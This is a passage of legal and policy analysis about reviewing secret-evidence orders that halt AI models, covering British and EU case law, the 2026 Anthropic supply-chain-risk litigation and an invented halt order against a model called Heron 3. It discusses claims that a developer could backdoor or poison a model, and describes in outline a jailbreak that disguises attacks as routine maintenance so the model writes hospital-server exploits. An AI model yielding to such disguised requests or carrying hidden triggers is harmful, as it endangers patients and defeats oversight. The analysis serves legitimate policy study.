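The British rule does not cover every case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court did not require it for an employee who had lost his security clearance. Ouseley found that judges commonly did not apply it when a claimant sued under the 2013 Act, though they did apply it to asset freezes. A developer contesting a halt order would also be the one suing, but it would be in much the same position as someone whose assets the state had frozen, so it would have a good argument for being given a gist.

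A gist, or summary of the secret evidence, lets the developer's engineers contradict the government directly, which they can do better than any lawyer. It fails if it omits the government's reason for thinking the model dangerous. "Your model did well in a secret hacking test" has this flaw, as did the evidence about money in *A v. United Kingdom*, because it states only a fact that the developer may accept.

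### Bank Mellat and the 20-minute hearing

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the country's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The order lasted a year and effectively shut the bank's British business. The bank challenged the order. It received a gist of the secret evidence, and special advocates represented its interests at a closed hearing. The High Court ruled against the bank, issuing an open judgment and a much shorter closed one. The bank then lost in the Court of Appeal.

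The Supreme Court heard the bank's appeal in March 2013. On the last day, the Treasury's lawyer asked the judges to read the closed judgment, saying it could affect the result. The special advocates, who had read it, said the judges did not need to. The judges doubted that it would help, but they were thinking of ruling against the Treasury and could not be certain without reading it. A bare majority decided to hold a closed hearing, which lasted about 20 minutes.

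Neuberger (2013), in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)*, wrote that the closed session had been pointless because the closed judgment only added some detail to findings that nobody was disputing on appeal. He advised trial judges to identify in their open judgments every conclusion that depends on closed material, and to say as much as they safely can about what that material contributed. He also told appeal courts to be "robust" when a government asks for a closed session. The episode shows how hard it is for a judge to refuse, because a government lawyer need only suggest that the secret material might matter, and the judge can't check without holding the closed session.

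The court then quashed the order, as New Law Journal's *Iran bank wins sanctions case* reported. Lord Sumption's separate judgment on the substance is especially relevant to AI. He found no rational explanation for the Treasury's decision to stop Bank Mellat and leave comparable banks alone, since any Iranian bank with international business carried the risk that a customer would use its services to help the nuclear programme. The Treasury had also failed to give the bank a chance to respond before acting.

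Secret evidence about Bank Mellat's customers, however detailed, could not answer that objection, because the missing evidence was about other banks. A government that halts one AI model because of a danger common to several could face the same objection. But the bank won more than two and a half years after the order had expired.

### Disclose the evidence or stop relying on it

A court can also make the government choose between disclosing evidence and doing without it. Under the 2013 Act, if a judge refuses permission to withhold evidence and the government still won't disclose it, the judge can bar the government from relying on it. If the evidence would have helped the other side, the judge can order the government to drop a point or make a concession. Ouseley heard of no case in which the government had still refused to disclose after such a ruling.

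The rule has limited force because the judge must normally let the government withhold anything that would damage national security. The government can then still rely on that material in closed hearings. Only the right to a fair trial can force it to choose between disclosing properly secret material and no longer relying on it. After *AF (No 3)*, the Home Secretary revoked AF's control order rather than disclose more of the case against him. In Canada, ministers withdrew evidence against Charkaoui in 2009 after a judge ordered them to disclose it. They conceded that the remaining evidence was not enough, and the security certificate against him ceased to have effect.

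The EU's Court of Justice took a more flexible approach in *Commission v Kadi* (2013), often called *Kadi II*. The EU had frozen the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the UN Security Council had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaida. The court said that at least one reason for the freeze must be specific and supported by evidence. If the authorities claim that evidence must stay secret, the court can read it and decide whether they are right. If they are wrong and still won't disclose it, the court ignores it. If they are right, the court considers a summary or another compromise, then decides how much weight the evidence deserves given that the affected person could not answer it.

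Most of the reasons the EU had given Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, and he denied them. The EU authorities then produced no supporting evidence, even to the judges, because the UN had given the European Commission only a summary of reasons. A halt order could fail in the same way if an agency acts on a conclusion from an allied government or another department without obtaining the evidence behind it.

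A rule that forces this choice protects developers the most but also puts the public at the most risk. If a spy inside a foreign laboratory is the only source for a true report, the government may have to expose that person or let a dangerous model back into use. *Kadi II* reduces this problem by letting a judge give undisclosed evidence some weight, but a judge without technical help may not know how much weight to give a secret test.

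### A technical expert for the court

A court-appointed expert reads the closed record and advises the judge without representing either side. American judges can appoint experts under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, and can also appoint a special master to help with difficult material. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit let a judge use a special master with a security clearance to sample a large collection of classified documents about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance can also call on outside advisers with technical expertise.

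The expert can tell the judge that a conclusion does not follow from the data, but has no duty to look for every argument that would help the developer. A special advocate has that duty but may lack the expert's knowledge, so the two would work well together. An expert also needs a clearance, so the government partly controls who can be chosen. An expert who knows AI well may still know little about the particular model, especially if its developer has published few details.

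### Is the danger peculiar to this model?

Suppose an agency halts a model because of a secret hacking test. The model broke into the target in 15 of 20 attempts, while a rival model succeeded in three of 20. The agency tells the judge that the halted model poses a danger that other models do not.

The developer had given the agency a version with its safeguards removed, as developers often do for government testing. The agency tested the rival through its public service, with the safeguards still on. In 20 attempts, the rival refused to answer 16 times, failed once and succeeded three times. The grading program counted every refusal as a failure. Excluding refusals, the rival succeeded in three of four attempts, which is also 75%.

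This would badly weaken the agency's claim, but it would not prove that the models were equally capable. A model with only a 40% success rate would still succeed on at least three of four attempts in about 18% of such tests. The rival may also have refused the harder requests. The sensible next step would be a second test, which could still show that the agency was right. The rival could be tested without safeguards, if its developer agreed, or both models could be tested with their normal safeguards on.

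A lawyer could read the whole file and miss that refusals had distorted the comparison. The summary shows scores of 75% and 15%, and the log of a refused attempt ends with the model saying it can't help. Someone unfamiliar with these systems might take that message as proof that the task was too hard. An engineer would probably check for refusals first, because they often distort such comparisons. But cleared counsel or a special advocate who noticed something odd could not ask the developer's engineers about it without revealing what was in the test.

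| Device | Who reads the closed record | Who can contradict the government | Would anyone notice the refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge | Nobody | Only by luck |
| Cleared counsel | The judge and the developer's lawyer | The lawyer, without the engineers' help | Perhaps, if engineers prepared the lawyer |
| Special advocate | The judge and the advocate | The advocate, mainly from the documents | Perhaps, if engineers prepared the advocate |
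| Court's expert | The judge and the expert | The expert, on technical points | Probably, with access to the logs |
| Compulsory gist | The judge; the developer gets a summary | The developer, on whatever the gist covers | Yes, if the gist gives the test conditions |
| Disclose or stop relying | The developer too, if the government discloses | The developer | Yes, or the test drops out of the case |

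Before reading the closed material, a special advocate can ask the developer's engineers for a list of the usual ways tests produce misleading results, including refusals, different time limits and unequal access to software tools. The advocate can then check the file against the list without contacting the engineers again. This won't catch a mistake that isn't on the list.

The gist could be as short as "The rival was tested through its public service." That would be enough for an engineer to see the problem, and it reveals none of the questions. An agency might resist naming the rival, but the problem would still be clear without the name.

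A cleared engineer could read the logs and propose a fair rerun. One of the developer's own staff would know the model best but would also learn the held-out questions, the same problem as in joint testing. An outside engineer chosen by the developer would be a reasonable compromise. The court could let this engineer read the logs and ask the developer's staff neutral questions, after the judge had checked that the wording revealed nothing confidential. The older Canadian practice suggests that such careful questioning is possible.

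### Would more readers mean more leaks?

Governments reply that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, even if everyone is honest. Chamberlain acknowledged that some of the closed material in British cases could put lives at risk if it became public. A lawyer who has seen the evidence and keeps talking to the client can reveal something by suddenly falling silent or changing the subject. For such reasons, British judges have rejected proposals to show national security evidence to a party's own lawyers under a duty of confidence. Ouseley found their reasons compelling and added that clients might press these lawyers to reveal what they knew.

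The limited evidence on accidental disclosure by special advocates is reassuring. Ouseley had neither seen nor heard of a case, although special advocates had often spoken publicly about their work. We can infer less from this about cleared counsel, because special advocates mostly stop talking to the excluded party once they have read the evidence. A leak could also go unnoticed.

American experience is harder to summarise, because nobody seems to have published a count of leaks by cleared counsel. In 2005 a jury convicted the lawyer Lynne Stewart of helping an imprisoned client send messages to his followers, in breach of restrictions she had agreed to follow. Her breach was serious, but it involved the client's messages rather than classified evidence. In 2009 lawyers for Guantánamo detainees filed a document containing secret information that the government had not given them. Investigators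 concluded that the defence team had broken no law, and traced a covert officer's name to John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had given it to a journalist.

The risk also depends on what the new reader sees. An engineer checking a test needs the logs, settings and grading rules, but usually doesn't need to know who reported the danger or how an intelligence agency learned of it. A judge can give the engineer the technical file and disclose the source's identity only to the special advocate. If the engineer leaked the file, the agency might lose a test that took months to write, but the leak would not expose the source.

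## What courts found in the record against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation was not a halt order. It restricted the use of Claude by the government and its contractors, while other customers kept their access. The government filed its whole administrative record on a public docket in California, so Anthropic saw the main evidence against it and its staff could respond. The case therefore shows what open testing can find in a national security file.

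### From a contract dispute to a designation

Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin signed on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

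On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company.

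Hegseth made his formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The company complained that it did not receive the determination itself until 16 days after its date. It had already sued in two courts on 9 March.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows him to exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

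| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand, though the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to reply beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find them unavailable and explain why to Congress | The agency head must find them unavailable |
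| Secrecy | The secretary may limit disclosure of his reasons | The agency may hold back what national security requires |
| Review | An ordinary suit in a district court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit under 41 U.S.C. § 1327 |

The urgent procedure in § 4713 only postpones the supplier's chance to reply. In a review under § 1327, the government can give the judges classified evidence ex parte and in camera, much as it can in sanctions cases. A supplier designated under both laws must challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results for Anthropic.

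### The four-page memorandum

The government's entire rationale under § 3252 was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Amodei at the time.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the Pentagon would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In his account, the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on restrictions beyond those in the law, sought a role in approving operations, criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned a particular military use of Claude.

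Some of these claims became less alarming once Michael explained them in court. The claim about an approval role referred to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it for an exception to a restriction. The question about a military operation was a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

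The rest of the file included a vendor's due diligence report, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described. The government also cited a news article about an internal memo in which Amodei attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. According to the government's index, the article appeared on 4 March, the day after the determination, and nothing in the record suggested that officials had known of the memo earlier.

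### How the backdoor claim collapsed

Anthropic answered the technical claims with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone installs it.

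The government's position then changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

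The remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. This had some basis, because a model trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances might pass ordinary tests. But the Pentagon offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such tampering, and it decides when to install a new version. Other suppliers could poison a model too, but the Pentagon argued that Anthropic was different because it could no longer trust the company.

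No independent expert seems to have checked Anthropic's account. Parloff, who covered the summary-judgment hearing for Lawfare, reported that both sides agreed the judge could decide the case on the written record. Lin accepted the technical description because the government did not contradict it. Still, the Pentagon had tested these models itself and had a strong reason to point out any mistake.

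Ramasamy's declaration was not in the administrative record, but Lin considered it because the record contained nothing about how the technology worked. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent the declaration to the Pentagon. Lin replied that the company had not known the basis for the designation until after it sued.

### Urgency, prior notice and secrecy

Lin applied the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test and held that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic had a protected interest because it had both suffered damage to its reputation and lost its right to compete for government work, the same combination that succeeded in *Hesai*. The risk of error was high because the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude worked, and Anthropic could easily have corrected that mistake. Lin cited *Ralls* on the value of a chance to rebut.

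The government said it was enough that Anthropic could seek reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin accepted that this can be enough in a real emergency, but she found no evidence of one. The Pentagon had dropped its claim about interference during operations, and it could decline to install any update it suspected. Anthropic made a related point in Washington, noting that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

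The government also argued that the procedure satisfied due process because § 3252 lets it limit disclosure. Lin disagreed, because obeying a statute does not excuse an agency from its constitutional duties. She added that the government had not shown that concerns about sensitive information had prevented it from giving notice. It would have struggled to show this, since it had published the whole record. Her order mentions no classified or privileged evidence, so she did not have to decide how to treat any. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces the docket of the Washington case and lists no classified filing there either.

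### Steps the Pentagon skipped

Congress wrote internal checks into § 3252 partly because the usual targets, foreign saboteurs, have few rights to a hearing. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors but called them harmless.

Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the file showed that anybody had considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees also omitted the required explanation. An obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. In court, the Pentagon said this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael had not raised that problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that ordinary rules appear to cover subcontractors.

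The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganisation. He had relevant expertise, but nobody had amended the regulation. The change also meant that the same official was assessing the company and bargaining with it. Involving a second office might have guarded against this.

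Lin refused to treat the errors as harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The D.C. Circuit soon applied that rule less generously to Anthropic than Lin's California court had.

### Retaliation and the relief

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. The company had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions and that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

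The government argued that it would have reached the same risk assessment if Anthropic had refused its contract terms silently. This is plausible, since the government acted only after Anthropic refused the terms. But Anthropic had worked under usage restrictions for two years and received high-level security approvals and praise in that time. Michael had also expressly listed Anthropic's hostility in the press as a reason for the increased risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would pursue a deal with a company he believed might sabotage military systems.

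She also held that Anthropic's conduct did not fit § 3252, because the statute targets covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over contract terms. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, and its lawyers asked the court to assume that he had not meant what he wrote.

Lin set aside the designation under § 3252 and granted permanent relief against agencies that had carried out the orders. Unlike the *Hesai* court, she did not leave the designation in force, because the Pentagon's errors went beyond procedure. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts. She refused to suspend the injunction for seven days, noting that the government had complied with her preliminary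 order for five months without showing any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April denied Anthropic's request to suspend the other designation, made under § 4713, while the case continued. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao did not decide who was right. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and agreed to hear the case quickly.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they considered the harm mainly financial and uncertain in size. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. If a developer reassures its customers after an order, a court may use the reassurance as evidence that the developer's losses are small.

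The judges gave more weight to the military's position. The United States was fighting a war, Anthropic had ruled out uses the Pentagon considered essential, and the two had disagreed about whether existing terms allowed certain operations. The Pentagon also relied on Anthropic for updates. Making the Pentagon keep an unwanted supplier of critical technology would have been a serious intrusion, even if its original reasons were weak. This is a good argument for a buyer's freedom to choose, but it would not easily extend to an order that stopped everyone else from using a model.

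The judges said that Amodei had "publicly" accused the Pentagon of lies, and treated this as evidence that relations had broken down. The quotation appears to come from his leaked internal memo. The leak may well have damaged relations, but a private message to employees is poor evidence that Anthropic chose a public fight.

Six weeks before the hearing, the judges also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, which was the crucial technical question.

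### The argument of 19 May and the September ruling

At the hearing on 19 May, two of the judges seemed to doubt that a court should second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried about the model's unpredictability and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

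*Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation while the case was pending and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court combined the cases. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

Katsas, joined by Rao, read "manipulate" broadly. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he held that a supplier manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, even with good intentions. Unlike § 3252, the statute does not require an adversary. The abandoned claim about access after deployment therefore did not change the result. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explained that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

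The Pentagon's practical concern was real, because a military commander cannot be sure that a model will carry out a lawful order if the company has built its own limits into it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quoted Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It argued that a company should not enter military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", but it agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review.

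The courts described Anthropic's power over Claude very differently. Lin found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was only a contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. Both can be partly true, since training affects what a model refuses even if nobody at Anthropic can intervene later. But refusals by one version of Claude are weak evidence about another. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government stressed in California, involved the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work. Anthropic had also fixed the problem.

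Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. He found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic notice, its reasons and a chance to contest the exclusion. The 16-day wait for the determination was short compared with the delay in *Ralls*, but nearly as long as the June export-control order lasted.

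Henderson wrote in her dissent that Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Its petition objects that the majority excused the Pentagon's procedural failures because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The majority's conclusion has some support, since the Pentagon reconsidered the designation in June and kept it after months of argument. However, officials are more likely to change course before they commit publicly, and Hegseth had declared his decision final in February. By June, his lawyers were defending it in two courts. The government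 opposed the rehearing on 18 November, and the petition was then still pending (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, reported no further action following the permanent injunction. The § 4713 designation remains in force. It bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but not in their work for other customers.

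### What would a judge reading alone have found?

No judge reviewed the government's record without hearing from Anthropic, so the comparison below is inference. It is based on a hypothetical careful judge who had that record and the relevant law, but no reply from the company.

| Problem | Visible in the file? | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| Michael wrote his reasons after the announcement | Yes, from the dates | Little |
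| The wrong office assessed the risk | Yes, by checking the regulation | Little |
| Nobody discussed milder measures | Yes | Little |
| Press criticism counted as a security risk | Yes, in Michael's own words | An account of the February meeting and its threats |
| Anthropic could not control deployed models | Only the lack of evidence that it could | An explanation of deployment, updates and testing |
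| Anthropic had accepted the disputed military use | Probably not | Amodei's earlier assurance |
| Michael still expected a deal on 4 March | No, the record omitted his email | The email |

A judge working alone would probably have caught the procedural errors by comparing the documents with the rules. The judge might also have suspected retaliation, since Trump and Hegseth had announced their motives in public. An agency that kept its reasons secret and its officials quiet would leave fewer clues to its motives.

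The backdoor claim would have been much harder to reject if Michael had been the judge's only source. The judge could have seen that he cited no technical evidence and asked him for some, as the D.C. Circuit's judges asked both sides. But in mid-March Michael was still declaring that Anthropic might well shut Claude off. The judge would have had an alarming answer from a senior official and, because courts usually defer to the military, a reason to accept it.

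Anthropic would not have needed the whole memorandum to correct this mistake. One sentence saying that the Pentagon believed Anthropic could disable Claude after delivery would probably have been enough. Ramasamy could have answered that concern without knowing who had raised it or which operations used the model. To answer the accusation that an executive had questioned a military operation, Anthropic would also have had to know which operation the Pentagon meant.

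In Washington, the majority knew that the government had abandoned the claim about deployed models but upheld the designation on other grounds. A developer that disproves the most frightening allegation in a file can still lose if the statute lets the agency act on a much milder one.

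## Writing a halt order that can be reviewed later

The Pentagon announced its designation of Anthropic before it wrote down its reasons. An agency in a hurry can avoid that mistake by recording its reasons before it acts, which takes hours rather than weeks. The following case is invented, including the company, the model and the numbers.

### An invented case: three pieces of evidence and one afternoon

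Larkfield sells access to a model called Heron 3. On a Tuesday in March, an agency with the power to issue halt orders holds three pieces of evidence:

- An intelligence service has intercepted a message in which a member of a ransomware gang says that the gang has "got Heron working" and will attack hospitals at the weekend. The message is classified.
- Government testers have run a held-out test of 12 hacking tasks. They left Heron 3's normal safeguards on and disguised each attack as routine software maintenance. The model wrote a working exploit for a hospital record server in nine tasks. A rival model did so in two under the same conditions.
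- A customer of Larkfield reported the maintenance trick the previous Thursday and enclosed one exploit that Heron 3 had written. The customer asked the agency to keep its name secret.

The official in charge decides to act that afternoon. An attack on hospitals could kill people, so a halt may be justified even if the message is probably wrong.

### Fixing the record

At 2 pm the official closes the file. It contains the three items, the testers' logs, an analyst's note on the message, a list of what nobody has checked, and an objection from a colleague who thinks the gang may be boasting or may mean an older Heron model. A records officer computes a hash of the file and sends the hash to the agency's inspector general, so that nobody can change the file later without being detected.

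Evidence that arrives after 2 pm goes into a second file. If it gives the agency a better reason for the halt, the agency can issue a new order with a new date, but it can't add the reason to the old one.

The official then sets out which claims rest on which evidence.

| Claim | Message | Test | Customer's report | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance trick gets past Heron 3's safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Whether it works for other kinds of attack |
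| Heron 3 then writes working exploits for hospital servers | No | Yes, in 9 of 12 tasks | Yes, one | Whether they work on a defended network |
| Other public models are much less useful for this | No | Yes, for one rival | No | All other models |
| A gang will use Heron 3 against hospitals this weekend | Yes | No | No | Whether the gang has access, and to which model |

The table shows that only the message supports the claim that an attack is close. The test and the customer's report both support the claim about the trick, but the testers learned the trick from the customer. Their test therefore confirms that it works, but not that two people discovered it separately. Without the table, the official might have written that three sources confirm the threat.

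### Stating the danger and the conduct to stop

The order states in one sentence that users can trick Heron 3 into writing attacks on hospital record servers. It requires Larkfield to stop serving the model to outside users by 6 pm. Larkfield can keep running Heron 3 internally to repair it and serving it to the hospital security teams on an attached list. It can also keep selling the older Heron 2 and training new models, because nothing in the file concerns either.

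The official considers a milder order that would block only requests to write code. She rejects it because Larkfield can't yet tell real maintenance from disguised attacks, and she records that reason. The Pentagon's file on Anthropic contained no reason for rejecting a milder measure.

Larkfield must also keep its logs and a copy of the model as it stood that afternoon, because a well-meant repair could otherwise destroy evidence that either side needs. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, would similarly require preserving the model's weights and telemetry.

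### A bad gist and a good one

The agency's lawyers first propose this summary for Larkfield:

> The agency has credible information from multiple sources, including classified intelligence, that malicious actors could exploit Heron 3 in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

This may all be true, but Larkfield can respond only by denying it. The phrase "multiple sources" leaves out that the urgency depends on a single message, and "credible" is as ambiguous as it was in the estimate on Iraq.

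A better gist draws on the same evidence:

> Users can get past the safeguards on Heron 3 (public version of 24 February) by presenting an attack as routine software maintenance. In a government test with those safeguards on, the model wrote working exploits for hospital record servers in 9 of 12 tasks. One other public model did so in 2 when tested in the same way. A customer had already reported the method and one exploit, and the testers took the method from that report. The agency is acting today because one source gave it further information, which it cannot describe and has not confirmed.

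Larkfield's engineers can reproduce the trick, try it on other models and search their logs for accounts that have used it. They can't answer the last sentence, but a judge can see from it which claim nobody outside the government has tested, and it stops the agency from later implying that it had several sources.

An earlier draft mentioned a criminal group and the coming weekend. The intelligence service struck out both details because a member of the group who saw them would realise that somebody was reading its messages. The remaining wording does not reveal whether the information came from those messages or from an informer.

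The official can test a gist in a few minutes by showing it to a government engineer who hasn't read the file and asking what she would check first. If she can't think of anything, the gist needs rewriting. The exact prompts go only to named engineers at Larkfield.

### Who may see the rest

The order also lists who may see each item, so that nobody has to negotiate access during the emergency.

| Evidence | Developer | Its cleared staff | Cleared counsel | Judge | Legislature |
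|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted message | The last sentence of the gist | An email address the gang uses, hidden in a list of 200 | The text, without how the service obtained it | Everything | The text and the analyst's note, for the intelligence committees |
| Held-out test | Scores, settings and three retired tasks with the model's answers | Logs of all 12 tasks, if they stay away from training | The same logs, with help from an outside engineer | Everything | Scores and settings; the tasks on request |
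| Customer's report | The method and the exploit | The same | The customer's name, under a protective order | Everything | The report; the name if a committee needs it |

This agency is fairly generous, since American law would usually let it refuse the access in the two middle columns. But it has a practical reason to grant some of that access, because a cleared engineer who finds the gang's address in Larkfield's logs would give the agency the confirmation it lacks. Hiding the address among 199 others lets the engineer search without learning which one is the gang's.

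### How Larkfield can get the order lifted

Anthropic observed after the June episode that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. They have none for when to stop acting either, so the order has to set its own. The halt on Heron 3 ends in any of three ways:

1. Larkfield adds a safeguard that blocks at least 95 of 100 new attempts, which the agency's testers write using the maintenance trick.
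2. Larkfield shows that two other public models write the same exploits about as often, and the agency has no other reason to single out Heron 3.
3. Fourteen days pass, unless the official signs a new finding based on the evidence as it then stands.

The pass mark of 95 separates good safeguards from poor ones quite well. If attempts are independent, a safeguard that blocks 90% of them on average has about a 6% chance of passing, while one that blocks 99% will almost certainly pass. But a developer that submitted the weaker safeguard five times would have about a 26% chance of passing at least once. The agency therefore requires Larkfield to explain what it has changed each time before it submits a safeguard again.

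The second condition could put a dangerous model back on sale, but halting Heron 3 alone protects few hospitals if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In that case, the agency might have to act against all three models, which would need a new order and probably better evidence.

The order names an analyst who must recheck the message within 72 hours, and it gives the agency seven days to answer any written reply from Larkfield. If the weekend passed without an attack, the reason for haste would be gone, and a renewed order could no longer rely on it. The message could still have been true, because the halt may have prevented the attack.

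### Signs that the procedure is failing

A reviewer can spot some failures without any technical knowledge:

- The agency adds reasons later. The reviewer compares the date of each document with the date of the order, as Judge Lin did with the Pentagon's file. New evidence is fine if the agency makes a new decision on it.
- Nobody could answer the gist. If every developer's reply is a bare denial, the agency is probably describing its conclusions and leaving out its evidence.
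- The agency classifies whole documents. Some intelligence reports have no releasable paragraph, but a test score or a customer's complaint usually does. A file in which every page carries the same marking suggests that nobody went through it.
- Nobody rechecks the evidence. The State Department set no date for this in Rahinah Ibrahim's case. A log with no entries after the order is a bad sign, even if the order was right.

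Good paperwork can also conceal a bad decision, because an official who has already made up her mind can fill in the table of claims to match. A reviewer should therefore look for the objection that the official overruled and ask the colleague who made it whether the file's account of it is fair.

### An inspector general and the wiretaps of Carter Page

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from inside American agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They can read classified files and interview the people who wrote them, which courts seldom do. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, showed in December 2019 how much such access can uncover.

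Horowitz reviewed four FBI applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side, had approved all four between October 2016 and June 2017. Horowitz found at least 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the applications left out that Page had for several years given another American agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer who later altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for that agency pleaded guilty in 2020.

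The judges could hardly have caught this, because the main problem was what the FBI had not told them. Horowitz's staff reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the wider investigation, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. In January 2020, the Justice Department conceded that the last two applications had lacked a sufficient basis.

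An FBI rule, much like the table of claims in the Heron case, already required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. Horowitz then examined 29 other applications. The FBI couldn't find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained errors or poorly supported facts, averaging about 20 each. The department later said that only two of the errors in the 29 applications were material and that neither had invalidated the surveillance. Many of the errors were presumably slips in dates and wording.

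Such a file shows whether each statement matches a document, but not what the author left out, so the agency in the Heron case also needs a list of contrary evidence. The list includes the colleague's objection and the fact that the message doesn't specify a version of the model.

Inspectors general can't lift a halt order, and they are slow. Horowitz reported more than two years after the wiretaps ended, which would be far too late for a developer whose model is offline. Inspectors general also depend on the executive branch. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Secretary of Homeland Security can block an inquiry by that department's inspector general to protect sensitive intelligence, but Congress must then be told why.

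### Review by legislators

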